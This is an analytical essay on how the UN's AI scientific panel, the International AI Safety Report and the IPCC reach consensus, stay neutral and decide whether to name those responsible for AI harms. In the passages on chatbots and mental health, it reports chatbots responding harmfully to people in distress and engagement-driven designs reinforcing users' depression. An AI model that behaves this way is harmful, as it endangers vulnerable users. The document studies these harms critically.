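# Consensus, neutrality and accountability in international scientific assessments of AI risk

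## The panels that assess AI risk and the dispute over naming

An international scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the state of existing research for decision-makers, usually governments. The best known are the climate change assessments, which began in 1990. Two such efforts now cover artificial intelligence (AI). One is the International AI Safety Report (the AI Safety Report), which came out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. The other is the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a body of 40 experts within the United Nations. The experts behind both try to inform policy without recommending any, and both groups aim for broad agreement. When the UN Panel released its first report in July 2026, critics complained that it described the harms of AI but left out the people and companies behind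 them. The Panel's co-chairs had already answered this at the launch, saying that governments that distrust one another can all use the report because the Panel does not tell any of them what to do.

### What a scientific assessment is

Scientific assessments review existing research and tell governments how solid it is, without running new experiments. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers chatbots and mental health, a subject that shows how assessment differs from related work. Researchers test how chatbots respond to people in distress, and the report cites studies that documented harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Regulators decide which products may be sold, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved several AI-based digital assistants. Courts and coroners investigate individual cases, and claimants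 have gone to court alleging that failures to respond properly to suicidal thoughts led to deaths. The Panel draws on all of this work but cannot license a product or summon a witness, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel rules out setting rules, enforcing standards or prescribing policy.

Assessors therefore depend on what others make available. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, but AI companies hold much of the material needed to assess AI. The UN Panel reports that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

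Governments want such assessments partly because they do not trust one another's experts. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that managing the risks will require coordination among actors with different interests, values and perceptions. A shared account of the facts gives those actors a basis for negotiation.

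### The UN Panel, the AI Safety Report and the IPCC

The UN General Assembly established the UN Panel without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025). The Secretary-General recommended 40 of the more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace laureate. The Assembly asked for one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs when the members see a need, and excluded military AI from their remit. The members finished the first report (the Preliminary Report) within about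 three months of their first meeting and released it on 1 July 2026. Days later, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN forum that the Assembly created alongside the Panel. At the release, the United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

The AI Safety Report is older than the UN Panel and has a narrower scope. The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned it, and Bengio chairs it too. An interim edition came out in May 2024, with panel members from 30 nations, the European Union and the UN, according to the UK government. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) covers the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many tasks. The UN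 Panel's remit also includes opportunities and social impacts. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

Both bodies can be compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments. Hundreds of scientists write its reports as unpaid volunteers, in cycles of roughly five to eight years; the sixth cycle ended in 2023. At the end of the work, governments and authors agree on every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers, a procedure known as line-by-line approval. The UN Panel has no such step. According to the United Nations, the panel's findings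 are not subject to UN review or approval.

### Evidence without recommendations

The General Assembly asked the UN Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the IPCC has long described its own work in nearly the same terms. Under this rule, a panel may supply evidence that bears on a policy choice but may not recommend one. For example, the Panel reports that AI developers set their own risk thresholds and that nobody outside verifies them, but it may not tell governments to make outside verification compulsory.

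In practice the line is not always clear. The Preliminary Report also calls platforms for dialogue between developers, states and scientists "critical" and describes a UN-based one as a promising option, which comes close to advice. Most readers of a risk report want the gaps it identifies to be closed, so for them a statement of what would close a gap is in effect a recommendation.

### Broad consensus

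Broad consensus means that the members of a panel generally agree with a text, without each of them endorsing every point. The Preliminary Report opens with a disclaimer to almost exactly this effect. Readers can infer that the group let each sentence stand, but not how many members had doubts about it. Ressa went further at the United Nations launch briefing, where she called the contents "the minimum we all agree on". That does not quite match the disclaimer, under which any member may privately reject any given sentence.

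The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a different arrangement, in which a separate advisory council would review the experts' draft, add footnotes with dissenting opinions, and change the wording where two thirds of the council agreed. Readers would then have seen at least some of the disagreement. The General Assembly included no such provisions in its resolution.

Agreement within a panel also differs from agreement among researchers at large. The Panel reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and effects near zero in Danish data. Forty people can agree to report both results while holding different views of what AI will do to jobs.

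### Neutrality, independence and accuracy

People often use "neutrality", "independence" and "accuracy" interchangeably, but much of the argument about the UN Panel depends on the differences between them. Neutrality means not taking sides between governments, interests or policies. Independence means freedom from control or undue influence by governments, companies and funders. Accuracy means that the statements are true.

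Independence, neutrality and accuracy can each be present without the others. A panel in 1960 that gave tobacco companies and cancer researchers equal room would have been neutral between them but wrong about cigarettes. A scientist on a company's payroll is not independent but may still publish a correct result. An expert whom nobody controls is independent, but is not neutral if she campaigns for a ban. A finding that reflects badly on one industry can therefore be both independent and accurate. Whether it is also neutral is less settled. Some readers think a true statement about responsibility takes no side, while others think that choosing to print it does.

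The UN Panel's safeguards mostly concern independence. Members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN General Assembly also requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, both when they are nominated and while they serve. The Panel's word for neutrality is "balanced", which it defines as weighing data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism. This definition does not cover how to treat a company and the people who say it harmed them.

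### Accountability, attribution and liability

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A relation that lacks any of these parts is weaker than accountability. For example, a company that publishes a safety report nobody can question is not accountable in this sense, though it may be open.

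The dispute over AI assessments involves two different actors: whoever causes a harm, such as a company that releases a dangerous product, and the panel itself. The company's forum might be a court, a regulator or a parliament. The UN Panel's co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear states' views there, and the Assembly may decide in its 2027 review of UN digital policy whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference. By Bovens's test, the Assembly is a forum that can impose a sanction, though the judges are governments and not the people whom AI affects. A panel can be fully accountable for its own work without making companies accountable for their products.

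Attribution is a finding, backed by evidence, that a particular cause or actor contributed to a particular harm. It can help a forum hold someone accountable, but it compels nobody to appear and carries no penalty. Legal liability is narrower. It exists where the law makes an actor answerable for a harm, and courts decide it by rules of proof that scientists do not use. A company may have contributed to an injury without breaking any law, and under some product laws it may have to pay even if it was not careless. The UN Panel describes the claims in lawsuits over chatbots and suicide as allegations, and until somebody has tested them, they establish neither attribution nor liability.

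### Three levels of naming

In this dispute, naming means identifying who is responsible for a harm, so mentioning a company is not enough. The Preliminary Report mentions ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA, which dominate steps in making advanced chips, but the passage is about market share and does not link any of them to a harm.

Authors can name those responsible for a harm at three levels: a kind of actor, an industry, or a particular company or state. Suppose a panel starts with this invented finding: "Conversations with AI chatbots have worsened depression in some teenagers." The sentence gives the conversations as the cause and identifies no one as responsible. The panel could rewrite it as follows.

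- A kind of actor: "Developers who trained chatbots to keep users talking have worsened depression in some teenagers."
- An industry: "The companion-chatbot industry, which earns more the longer its customers talk, has worsened depression in some teenagers."
- A particular company: "Company X trained its chatbot to keep users talking, and so worsened depression in some of the teenagers who used it."

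Each version needs different evidence. The first needs studies that link a design choice to the harm. The second adds a claim about money and also needs evidence that the practice is common across the industry, since otherwise it is unfair to firms that do something else. The third needs records from one firm, such as training decisions, conversation logs and perhaps internal warnings, and the firm usually holds them. A panel that declines to name Company X may therefore be timid, or it may lack the documents. Lacking documents is a weaker excuse for avoiding the first version, because published research on design choices may be enough.

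### The evidence dilemma

The UN Panel, citing the AI Safety Report, describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments making decisions about AI. If they act early, on thin evidence, they may burden a useful product or regulate the wrong cause, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may have spread or become impossible to undo.

The gap arises because AI systems improve faster than researchers can study their effects. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. Bengio told reporters at the United Nations briefing that a study of AI's effect on jobs takes one or two years, and that the systems keep improving in the meantime. The systems such a study covers are therefore out of date by the time it appears.

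The Panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". Its members point to tests that keep pace with the systems, monitoring after release and incident reporting, all of which would provide evidence sooner. But the evidence needed to name a company is likely to take longer to gather than evidence of harm. Doctors can notice that teenagers are getting worse well before anyone can show which decision at which company contributed. Waiting for that proof may keep names out of a panel's reports for years, but a panel that names companies without it may accuse the wrong one and lose some of the trust that makes its reports useful.

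### The dispute of July 2026

The Preliminary Report came out on 1 July, and the Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July. Within just over two weeks, four positions had emerged in the debate about the report.

The Panel's co-chairs hold that consensus and the refusal to recommend are what allow rival governments to accept the same evidence.

Critics want the Panel to name the companies and industries responsible, or at least the people who build the systems. They include Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, and the Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, in its *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel*.

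A different complaint concerns the Panel's independence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the report leaves this question unresolved. The corresponding remedy is for panels to publish their internal disagreements and their members' interests.

The remaining position is that scientists should describe the harms and leave the naming to courts, regulators and technical evaluators, who can obtain a company's records and hear its defence.

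## How mandates and procedures limit what a panel can say

Critics of the UN Panel are right to blame its members for leaving out company names only if the members were free to include them and chose not to. If governments forbade it, the complaint belongs with the General Assembly. One way to find out is to trace a single finding from the mandate to the published report and see who could block or reword it. Suppose some members want to say that developers who trained chatbots to keep users talking have worsened depression in some teenagers, and others also want to name Company X.

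### The scope that governments set

The chatbot finding fits the mandate because the UN General Assembly, in resolution 79/325, asked for assessments of existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and depression among users is an impact. But if no researcher has compared chatbots that hold users' attention with chatbots that do not, the Panel cannot take the finding further, because it has no mandate to run the comparison itself.

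The UN General Assembly also excluded military AI, and negotiators extended that exclusion over successive drafts. The second revision of the draft resolution used the phrase "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement from which the Panel grew. The third revision limited the resolution itself to civilian AI, and by 17 July 2025 the draft limited the Panel's activities in the same way. The final resolution keeps that wording, although in the preamble rather than the numbered instructions.

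The members treat the limit as binding. Section 4.2 of the United Nations Panel's Preliminary Report excludes military applications, autonomous weapons, and military-related malicious uses of chemical and biological technology. Elsewhere, the report discusses how AI lowers the expertise that non-state actors need to develop dangerous biological agents. The Panel can therefore report that AI makes it easier for a terrorist group to engineer a pathogen, but it cannot report the same about a state's armed forces, however good the evidence.

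The instruction to be "non-prescriptive" would rule out a call to ban chatbots that maximise engagement, but not the finding about depression, which is a claim about what caused a harm and contains no advice.

Governments seemed unsure what the instruction meant. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026) is an automatically generated record of the co-chairs' briefing to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of 134 developing countries, asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Brazil's delegate also looked forward to recommendations. India's delegate wanted strict adherence to the mandate and warned the Panel against policy prescription. The EU's delegate asked how the Panel would tell governments that a finding called for action without overstepping.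 Bengio replied that the Panel makes no recommendations because it would quickly become politicised if it did.

### Who chooses the members

The people who choose a panel's members influence which sentences the panel proposes, though appointing members doesn't let them delete any. For example, a panel without an expert on children might never raise the chatbot finding.

The July 2025 draft gave governments no special role in proposing names for the Secretary-General's list. Under the final resolution, the Secretary-General is to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". The draft also allowed no more than two members with the same employer or other affiliation, and the final resolution extends that limit to nationality.

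These changes came out of a dispute over how close governments should be to the Panel. Tony Oweke represented the developing countries' bloc in UN negotiations on AI and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. In *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he says the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominations. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The line about nominations looks like a partial concession to the bloc, but the text leaves out the administrative guidance. In the UN's official press account of the adoption, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate speaks of the "considerable flexibility" that the bloc had shown, and Denmark's, speaking for the EU, stresses scientific independence.

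Governments have influence over the panel at the start and almost none later. They may put forward a candidate and vote on the list, but members then promise to take no instructions from them. Such a promise is less able to exclude influence from employers because, by Oweke's count, four of the forty members have their main jobs at large American technology firms.

### Evidence that companies choose to publish

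The Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand documents, question employees or inspect a system. Members may "consult informally with external experts", who are free to decline. The Panel cannot use a company's internal records unless the company shares them or a researcher, regulator or court has made them public.

In the Preliminary Report, the Panel states that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds. It cites four documents for this, all from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It cites two Anthropic publications for the point that nobody outside the companies verifies those thresholds. Both statements may well be right, but the Panel is relying on the companies for evidence about their own conduct.

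Outside researchers face a similar obstacle. The Panel reports that companies largely design the methods others use to judge the safety of their products. One promising technique uses a model's internal activity to predict whether it is being honest, but outsiders can apply it to a closed model only if the developer grants deeper access. Monitoring after release depends partly on usage data that developers provide, and there is no common standard for analysing it.

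In the chatbot example, published experiments could support the sentence about developers, but the sentence about Company X needs the firm's own records. These may still become public through regulators or courts. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents in the European Union, and a lawsuit may force a company to disclose its records. The Panel can cite such material once it is public but cannot speed up its release.

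A panel that relies on published evidence will have plenty to cite from companies that report their own failures in detail, but nothing from secretive ones. If it named companies based on that evidence alone, it could end up naming the most open ones and giving the others a reason to stay quiet.

### Three months of drafting

The members had only about three months. At the June briefing, Bengio said they had formed seven working groups, according to UN Transcripts. Each member ranked the groups and joined the one that best suited his or her expertise. A volunteer in each kept the group on schedule but had no extra say over the content. The chatbot finding would have started in the group on cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety.

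Every member could read the other working groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole Panel met weekly, so an economist or a robotics engineer could have challenged the sentence while it was still in draft. At a three-day meeting in Madrid in April, the members also set up a smaller editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. This group made the urgent decisions about the text, in meetings that any member could join.

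This process is open, but it is slow when members disagree. Ressa told the Assembly that the members had "roughly a month to argue this all out", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and the most negotiation. Members can soften a disputed sentence in an afternoon, while settling the dispute might take weeks, so such a deadline makes cautious wording more likely even if nobody sets out to protect a company. How often this happened is unknown, and neither co-chair mentioned a dropped finding in their opening statements.

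Bengio did not describe any review of the draft by outside experts. He spoke of setting up a way to consult them in future, and the members call their first report a foundation for wider consultation. Outside readers might have asked why a sentence about chatbot design did not mention the designers, or found errors that forty busy people missed. The next round should leave more time for outside review, since the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives May 2027 as the date of the next Global Dialogue, about ten months after the first.

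### Sign-off and the disclaimer

In Madrid the members discussed what would happen if one of them held up the whole report over a strong disagreement with a conclusion. They agreed that each member would read the full text at the end and give it a "go" or a "no-go". A member who refused could have the disagreement stated at the end of the report, but nobody used this option. Bengio concluded that no single member can veto the majority's view.

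A single opponent therefore could not have kept the chatbot finding out of the text, but a larger group probably could have. Bengio also said that reaching consensus sometimes meant writing about the points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed, but he did not say how large a majority that was. The sign-off gives little recourse to members who disagreed with such a decision. As he described it, members voted on the whole text, so a member who thought one sentence too weak would have had to vote against some fifty pages to object to it.

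Once the members have signed off, no government or UN office approves the text. In the disclaimer, the members write that they "exercised full discretion over the inclusion of the content", so they can hardly deny responsibility for what they left out.

The disclaimer also states that information about specific companies or products does not imply that the United Nations endorses them, and neither does the omission of similar products. This passage would be unnecessary if the Panel could not mention companies, but it covers only endorsement, not blame. The resolution, the United Nations FAQ on the Panel and the disclaimer contain no rule against naming a company, an industry or a state as responsible for a harm. As UN experts on mission, members are also subject to general regulations on their personal conduct and accountability.

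The members did publish something close to the first version of the chatbot finding. They wrote that conversational systems "designed for engagement" can reinforce negative emotions and encourage overreliance. They did not mention the designers, although neither the resolution nor the disclaimer required this omission.

### Where the Panel's secretariat sits

A secretariat can influence a report without voting on it, for example by preparing drafts or choosing what goes on an agenda. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to make the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) the UN Panel's secretariat and wanted to draw on a working group that spans many UN agencies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, who question the Panel's independence, give a different account of where the secretariat sits.

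Oweke is right that the Assembly did not give ODET the job of coordinating the secretariat. Its resolution named no office and asked the Secretary-General to arrange support from across the UN system, including the inter-agency working group. But ODET now coordinates the secretariat, according to the United Nations FAQ. The Preliminary Report lists the head of ODET, Amandeep Singh Gill, as coordinator, and all eight people it lists for coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications also work at ODET. Other agencies, including the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, supplied nine rapporteurs.

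The division of labour has also shifted slightly from what governments intended. According to Oweke, they wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. The secretariat also gives "substantive support as requested by the Panel", according to the FAQ, although it does not direct the scientific work. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting. To protect the Panel's independence, they answer to the Panel on content and to the university only on administrative matters.

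### The AI Safety Report

The AI Safety Report follows a shorter process, with governments more closely involved in the text. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice that accompanies the report's principles and procedures, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair the work, and the panel of mostly government nominees advises him as the report develops.

The chatbot finding would be within scope, because chatbots run on general-purpose AI. It would then go to the experts who write the report, and the government nominees could comment on it. The experts have full discretion over the content, so those comments could change the finding only if the experts accepted them. The experts also refrain from recommending policy, which would again rule out advice on chatbots but not a finding about them. Like the UN Panel, they have no legal power to obtain a company's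 records.

These procedures provide for disagreement more firmly than resolution 79/325 does. According to the notice, the report should acknowledge where and why experts in the wider community disagree, and present the debate objectively. Contributors should work towards consensus, but the report can note dissenting views where differences persist. Bengio also chairs the panel created by the resolution, whose members had to devise their own provision for dissent a month after they first met.

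Government advisers have no vote on the wording, but they have access to the writers and might still affect it. A nominee from a country with large AI companies could press for a softer phrase, and the Chair might accept it to keep that country involved.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

According to Oweke, governments at the IPCC and the equivalent body for biodiversity help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A plenary of all member states sets the rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest and the roles of experts.

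The approval session comes last. By then, the authors have written a long report and a draft of the much shorter Summary for Policymakers, and governments have sent in written comments. Delegates and authors meet, usually for about a week, and go through the Summary one sentence at a time. Any delegation may object to a sentence or suggest different wording. The authors then advise whether the new wording is consistent with the long report. If the delegates cannot agree, a smaller group drafts a new version and brings it back. The chair closes discussion of a sentence once no government objects.

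Governments accept the long report as a whole, so a sentence cut from the Summary can remain in the chapters, where fewer people will read it.

Line-by-line approval is much better at keeping false statements out of a summary than vague ones. Suppose delegates were reviewing the chatbot finding in such a session. A delegate could not replace it with a claim that chatbots are harmless, because the authors would answer that the chapters show the opposite. But a delegate could suggest changing "developers who trained chatbots to keep users talking" to "some chatbot designs". The new sentence would also be true and consistent with the chapters, so the authors could argue that readers would lose information, but they could not reject the change as an error.

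Oweke notes that IPCC approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised, and that reports take years to complete. He also considers the long cycles useful because they allow extensive review of the drafts. The UN Panel avoids the delay but lacks this extensive review.

The table follows the chatbot finding through the three bodies.

| Step | UN Panel | AI Safety Report | IPCC |
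|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI: opportunities, risks and impacts | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate change; governments help to define the questions |
| Choice of people | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | UK commissioned the Chair; governments nominate advisers | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them |
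| Evidence | Existing research; no power to compel documents | Existing research; no power to compel documents | Existing research; no power to compel documents |
| Drafting | 40 members in seven working groups | Chair and more than 100 experts | Hundreds of volunteer scientists |
| Review before release | By the members themselves | By government-nominated advisers, among others | By experts and governments, over several drafts |
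| Final approval | Members sign off; no single member has a veto | Experts have full discretion | Governments and authors agree on every sentence of the Summary |
| Dissent | Possible statement at the end of the report; unused in 2026 | Report can note dissenting views | Delegates negotiate until no government objects |
| Whose text it is | The members', by broad consensus; not the UN's or any government's | The experts' | Authors' and governments' together, in the Summary |
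| Greatest obstacle to naming Company X | Missing records, then the members' agreement | Missing records, then the experts' judgement | Missing records, then any objecting government |

### Other designs for the UN Panel

The Assembly could have chosen a design closer to the IPCC's, such as the Oxford proposal by Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. It would place an advisory council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The council would approve the choice of experts and the final report. It could also add footnotes to the experts' draft, or change the wording by a two-thirds majority, which would be at least 27 states.

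Under these rules, a single government that opposed the chatbot finding could not have removed it, and 14 that supported it could have kept it in. Morse and colleagues argue that this procedure suits a yearly report better than the consensus that the IPCC requires. They also point out that AI touches more subjects than a traditional scientific panel covers. However, 27 governments could overrule the experts on a scientific statement. IPCC authors can at least hold delegates to what the long report says, and the UN Panel's members face no such vote.

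The Oxford proposal has stricter membership rules. It would bar current employees of governments and companies from the expert committee, along with anyone they pay substantial consulting fees, but would allow former employees. Each working group could include up to three people with industry ties, who could contribute inside knowledge but would not draft the main report. The committee would also follow a norm of including all credible positions on an issue. If its members disagreed about chatbots and depression, they would be expected to publish both views, whereas members of the UN Panel may leave the subject out.

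In his analysis for CFR, Oweke warns that a panel loses scientific credibility when governments interfere too much, and loses its use to policymakers when it has no connection with them. He thinks the Assembly left the Panel's procedures open because governments could not agree on them, and passed a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The IPCC's scientists work under rules that governments wrote, while the Panel's members had to write rules and a report at the same time. Oweke sees an opportunity in the members' wide freedom to decide how they work and what form their reports take. But he thinks they will have to be open about how they make those decisions, and rigorous in selecting evidence and reviewing drafts. In his opening statement in June, Bengio explained how the members ran their meetings but not how they chose between conflicting studies.

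### Limits that members set for themselves

Governments wrote only some of the limits on the UN Panel into the resolution. They restricted it to civilian AI and existing research, ruled out policy prescription, and asked for a report every year in time for the Global Dialogue, but they did not require consensus. The Preliminary Report describes a mandate "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements", but the Assembly used neither word. It asked the Panel to follow principles of independence, scientific credibility and rigour, multidisciplinarity and inclusive participation. A report with a majority view and a signed minority view on every contested point would satisfy all of these principles.

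The UN General Assembly asked for a balance of geography and gender among the panel's members. The members themselves extended the idea to the contents of the report when they promised a "balanced" analysis. Few scientists would object to that promise, but since the members made it, they can decide whether it requires any restraint about naming those responsible.

According to UN Transcripts, Ressa listed confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on access to meetings and documents among the safeguards the Panel built against interference. These rules make it harder for a company or a ministry to lobby over a draft, but they also prevent readers from learning whether anyone proposed naming developers and who objected.

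Political pressure may also affect how members apply the written rules. India's delegate told the co-chairs that keeping to the agreed balance was essential to confidence in the Panel, and Russia's delegate expected a text that was "politically neutral in nature". Neither country can delete a sentence, but the members know that the Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the Panel continues on its present terms. Bengio told India's delegate that he completely agreed about keeping to the mandate. The mandate does not forbid naming those responsible, so his promise does not formally rule out what the critics want. In practice, members who want to keep the support of 193 governments may read the mandate more narrowly than its wording requires.

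The two versions of the chatbot finding therefore face different obstacles. The sentence about Company X would most likely fail for lack of records before the members argued over it. Published research could support the sentence about developers, which would then need only the members' agreement. The members could change how they reach agreement before the next report without going back to the Assembly, for instance by printing the size of the majority behind a contested finding. But they cannot obtain company records, and a General Assembly resolution could not force a private company to hand them over either.

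## The case for consensus and neutrality

Defenders of the UN Panel see its caution as a strength. They argue that a report whose authors agree on every finding, take no side and recommend nothing will get the attention of governments that would ignore a more pointed one.

### The co-chairs' reasons

Reporters pressed both co-chairs on this at the launch briefing on 1 July 2026. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new AI models before release. Another reporter, from the news agency AFP, said that the IPCC had also begun by explaining the science, and that "it didn't work".

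Ressa admitted that declining to recommend policy "may sound like a cop-out", but said that it made the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila". Bengio argued that truth and preferences are different kinds of things, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary, and said that people who had seen it advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. He said that policy belongs to the Global Dialogue. He added that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the UN, and he did not mean that scientists should stay out of politics.

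The co-chairs also defended consensus. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reported Ressa as saying that the Panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. In the transcript, she instead says that forty scientists who have to agree build towards the centre and do not "drift toward the most alarming claim", so readers are getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". In June she had told the General Assembly that "consensus has a cost", according to UN Transcripts.

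Neither co-chair explained at the launch why the report leaves out those responsible for harms, and no reporter asked. Bengio also avoided singling out institutions for praise. When a Reuters reporter asked which institution was doing good work on the economics of AI, he said he would not "select organizations and people".

There are four arguments for this caution: agreement among diverse experts is evidence; rival governments can agree only on a text that favours none of them; experts have no mandate to choose values for the public; and a panel that looks hostile will lose access to data and members.

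### Agreement among diverse experts

Ressa told reporters that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the work, because scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". Agreement among people with different training, employers and governments is less likely to come from a shared bias, so their conclusion is more likely to be true.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out the arithmetic of majority judgment in 1785. Suppose each of 40 panel members independently has a 60% chance of judging a claim correctly. The chance that more than half of them are right is about 87%. If all 40 instead trust the same study, which has a 60% chance of being right, they will all be right or all be wrong, and their agreement adds no evidence beyond the study itself.

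The argument therefore holds only if members are right more often than not and reach their views separately. The Panel's membership helps, since it covers 37 countries by Ressa's count and includes physicists, doctors and economists. But members negotiated the wording together, so their agreement does not amount to 40 separate verdicts. Discussion can spread mistakes as well as correct them. Members also rely on specialists. Ressa said she had learned a lot from an economist on the Panel, and a philosopher or roboticist who accepts a sentence about wages is mostly trusting the economists.

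Agreement between panels has a similar weakness. In July, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a discussion of the year's AI summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants saw views on AI risk converging, partly because the UN Panel and the AI Safety Report cover many of the same risks. But Bengio chairs both, and Ressa told the General Assembly that the Panel had "relied upon" the AI Safety Report's synthesis, so some of the convergence comes from counting the same source twice.

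Even at its strongest, this argument gives readers a reason to believe what the members published, but no reason to disbelieve a claim they left out.

### A text that rival governments can share

No government has to use the Panel's report. Chinese officials can ignore it if they think it favours American interests, and American officials can ignore it if they think it favours Chinese ones. Facts that both accept may be worth more than a sharper account that only one of them accepts, so defenders of neutrality conclude that the text must favour nobody.

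In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), David Cash, William Clark and colleagues supplied the usual vocabulary for this problem. They found that scientific information is likely to influence decisions when its users see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information meets scientific standards, salient information bears on its users' choices, and legitimate information comes from a process that users consider fair and respectful of their differing values and interests. The study also found that efforts to strengthen one of these qualities often weaken another. At the IPCC, for example, governments approve the summary line by line, which gives them a reason to see it as legitimate but may lead scientists to doubt it. The UN Panel has to earn legitimacy in other ways, such as wide membership and an even-handed text.

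Governments ask for neutrality, but China, France and India agree on the word more than on what it requires. At the June briefing China's delegate wanted the Panel to uphold "the spirit of scientific neutrality", according to UN Transcripts, and in the same speech hoped for practical, actionable recommendations. France's delegate also used the word, but meant distance from "power and money", and urged the members not to be afraid of sounding the alarm. India's delegate wanted equal attention to the ways developing countries can benefit from AI.

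Governments also differ from other groups on what matters most. Tanner and colleagues report that, across more than 1,500 written submissions made before the Geneva dialogue, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If the Panel had recommended putting either goal first, it would have taken a side in that disagreement.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai suggests that the approach can work. *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), which has no named author, appeared on the day the Geneva dialogue opened. It praises the Preliminary Report as "non-politicized" and as a common starting point for discussion, and welcomes the shift from competing opinions to evidence-based consensus. It also notes with approval that two Chinese scientists sit on the Panel and that the report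 covers Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

This is the kind of reception Ressa hoped for, but a university commentary is weak evidence of the Chinese government's views, and a Chinese university has an obvious reason to like a text that credits Chinese developers. The commentary also proposes subjects for later work, including export controls on chips and how to determine liability for damage caused by AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision. So at least one sympathetic reader did not think that neutrality rules out discussing responsibility.

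Supporters of international cooperation often point to successes in other fields. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include large AI companies. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), she argues that shared scientific foundations make lasting action possible. Her main example is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which governments created in 1944. It replaced a patchwork of national rules with a single framework. Bengio has made a similar comparison with nuclear risks. According to Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), he said that an international agreement on governing AI is now in every country's rational interest.

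Both comparisons support wide agreement among governments better than they support a panel that recommends nothing. The aviation body sets standards, and nuclear treaties impose limits on the states that sign them. The comparisons help the co-chairs' case only if governments must agree on facts before they can agree on rules. That is plausible, but neither example establishes it.

Fear of losing rival governments is a good reason to be careful about naming a state or a national champion, but a much weaker reason to leave out developers as a group. At the June briefing, Iran's delegate stressed the responsibility of technology companies, and Algeria's complained that they follow a logic of competition, power and profit. Neither government would be likely to see a sentence about chatbot developers as favouring a rival. Governments with large AI industries might object more, especially if the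 sentence named one of their companies.

### Leaving values to the public

Bengio's distinction between truth and preferences has a long history in philosophy. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, states the underlying principle that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. Philosophers call such values "non-epistemic" to distinguish them from values such as accuracy and consistency, which help scientists find out what is true.

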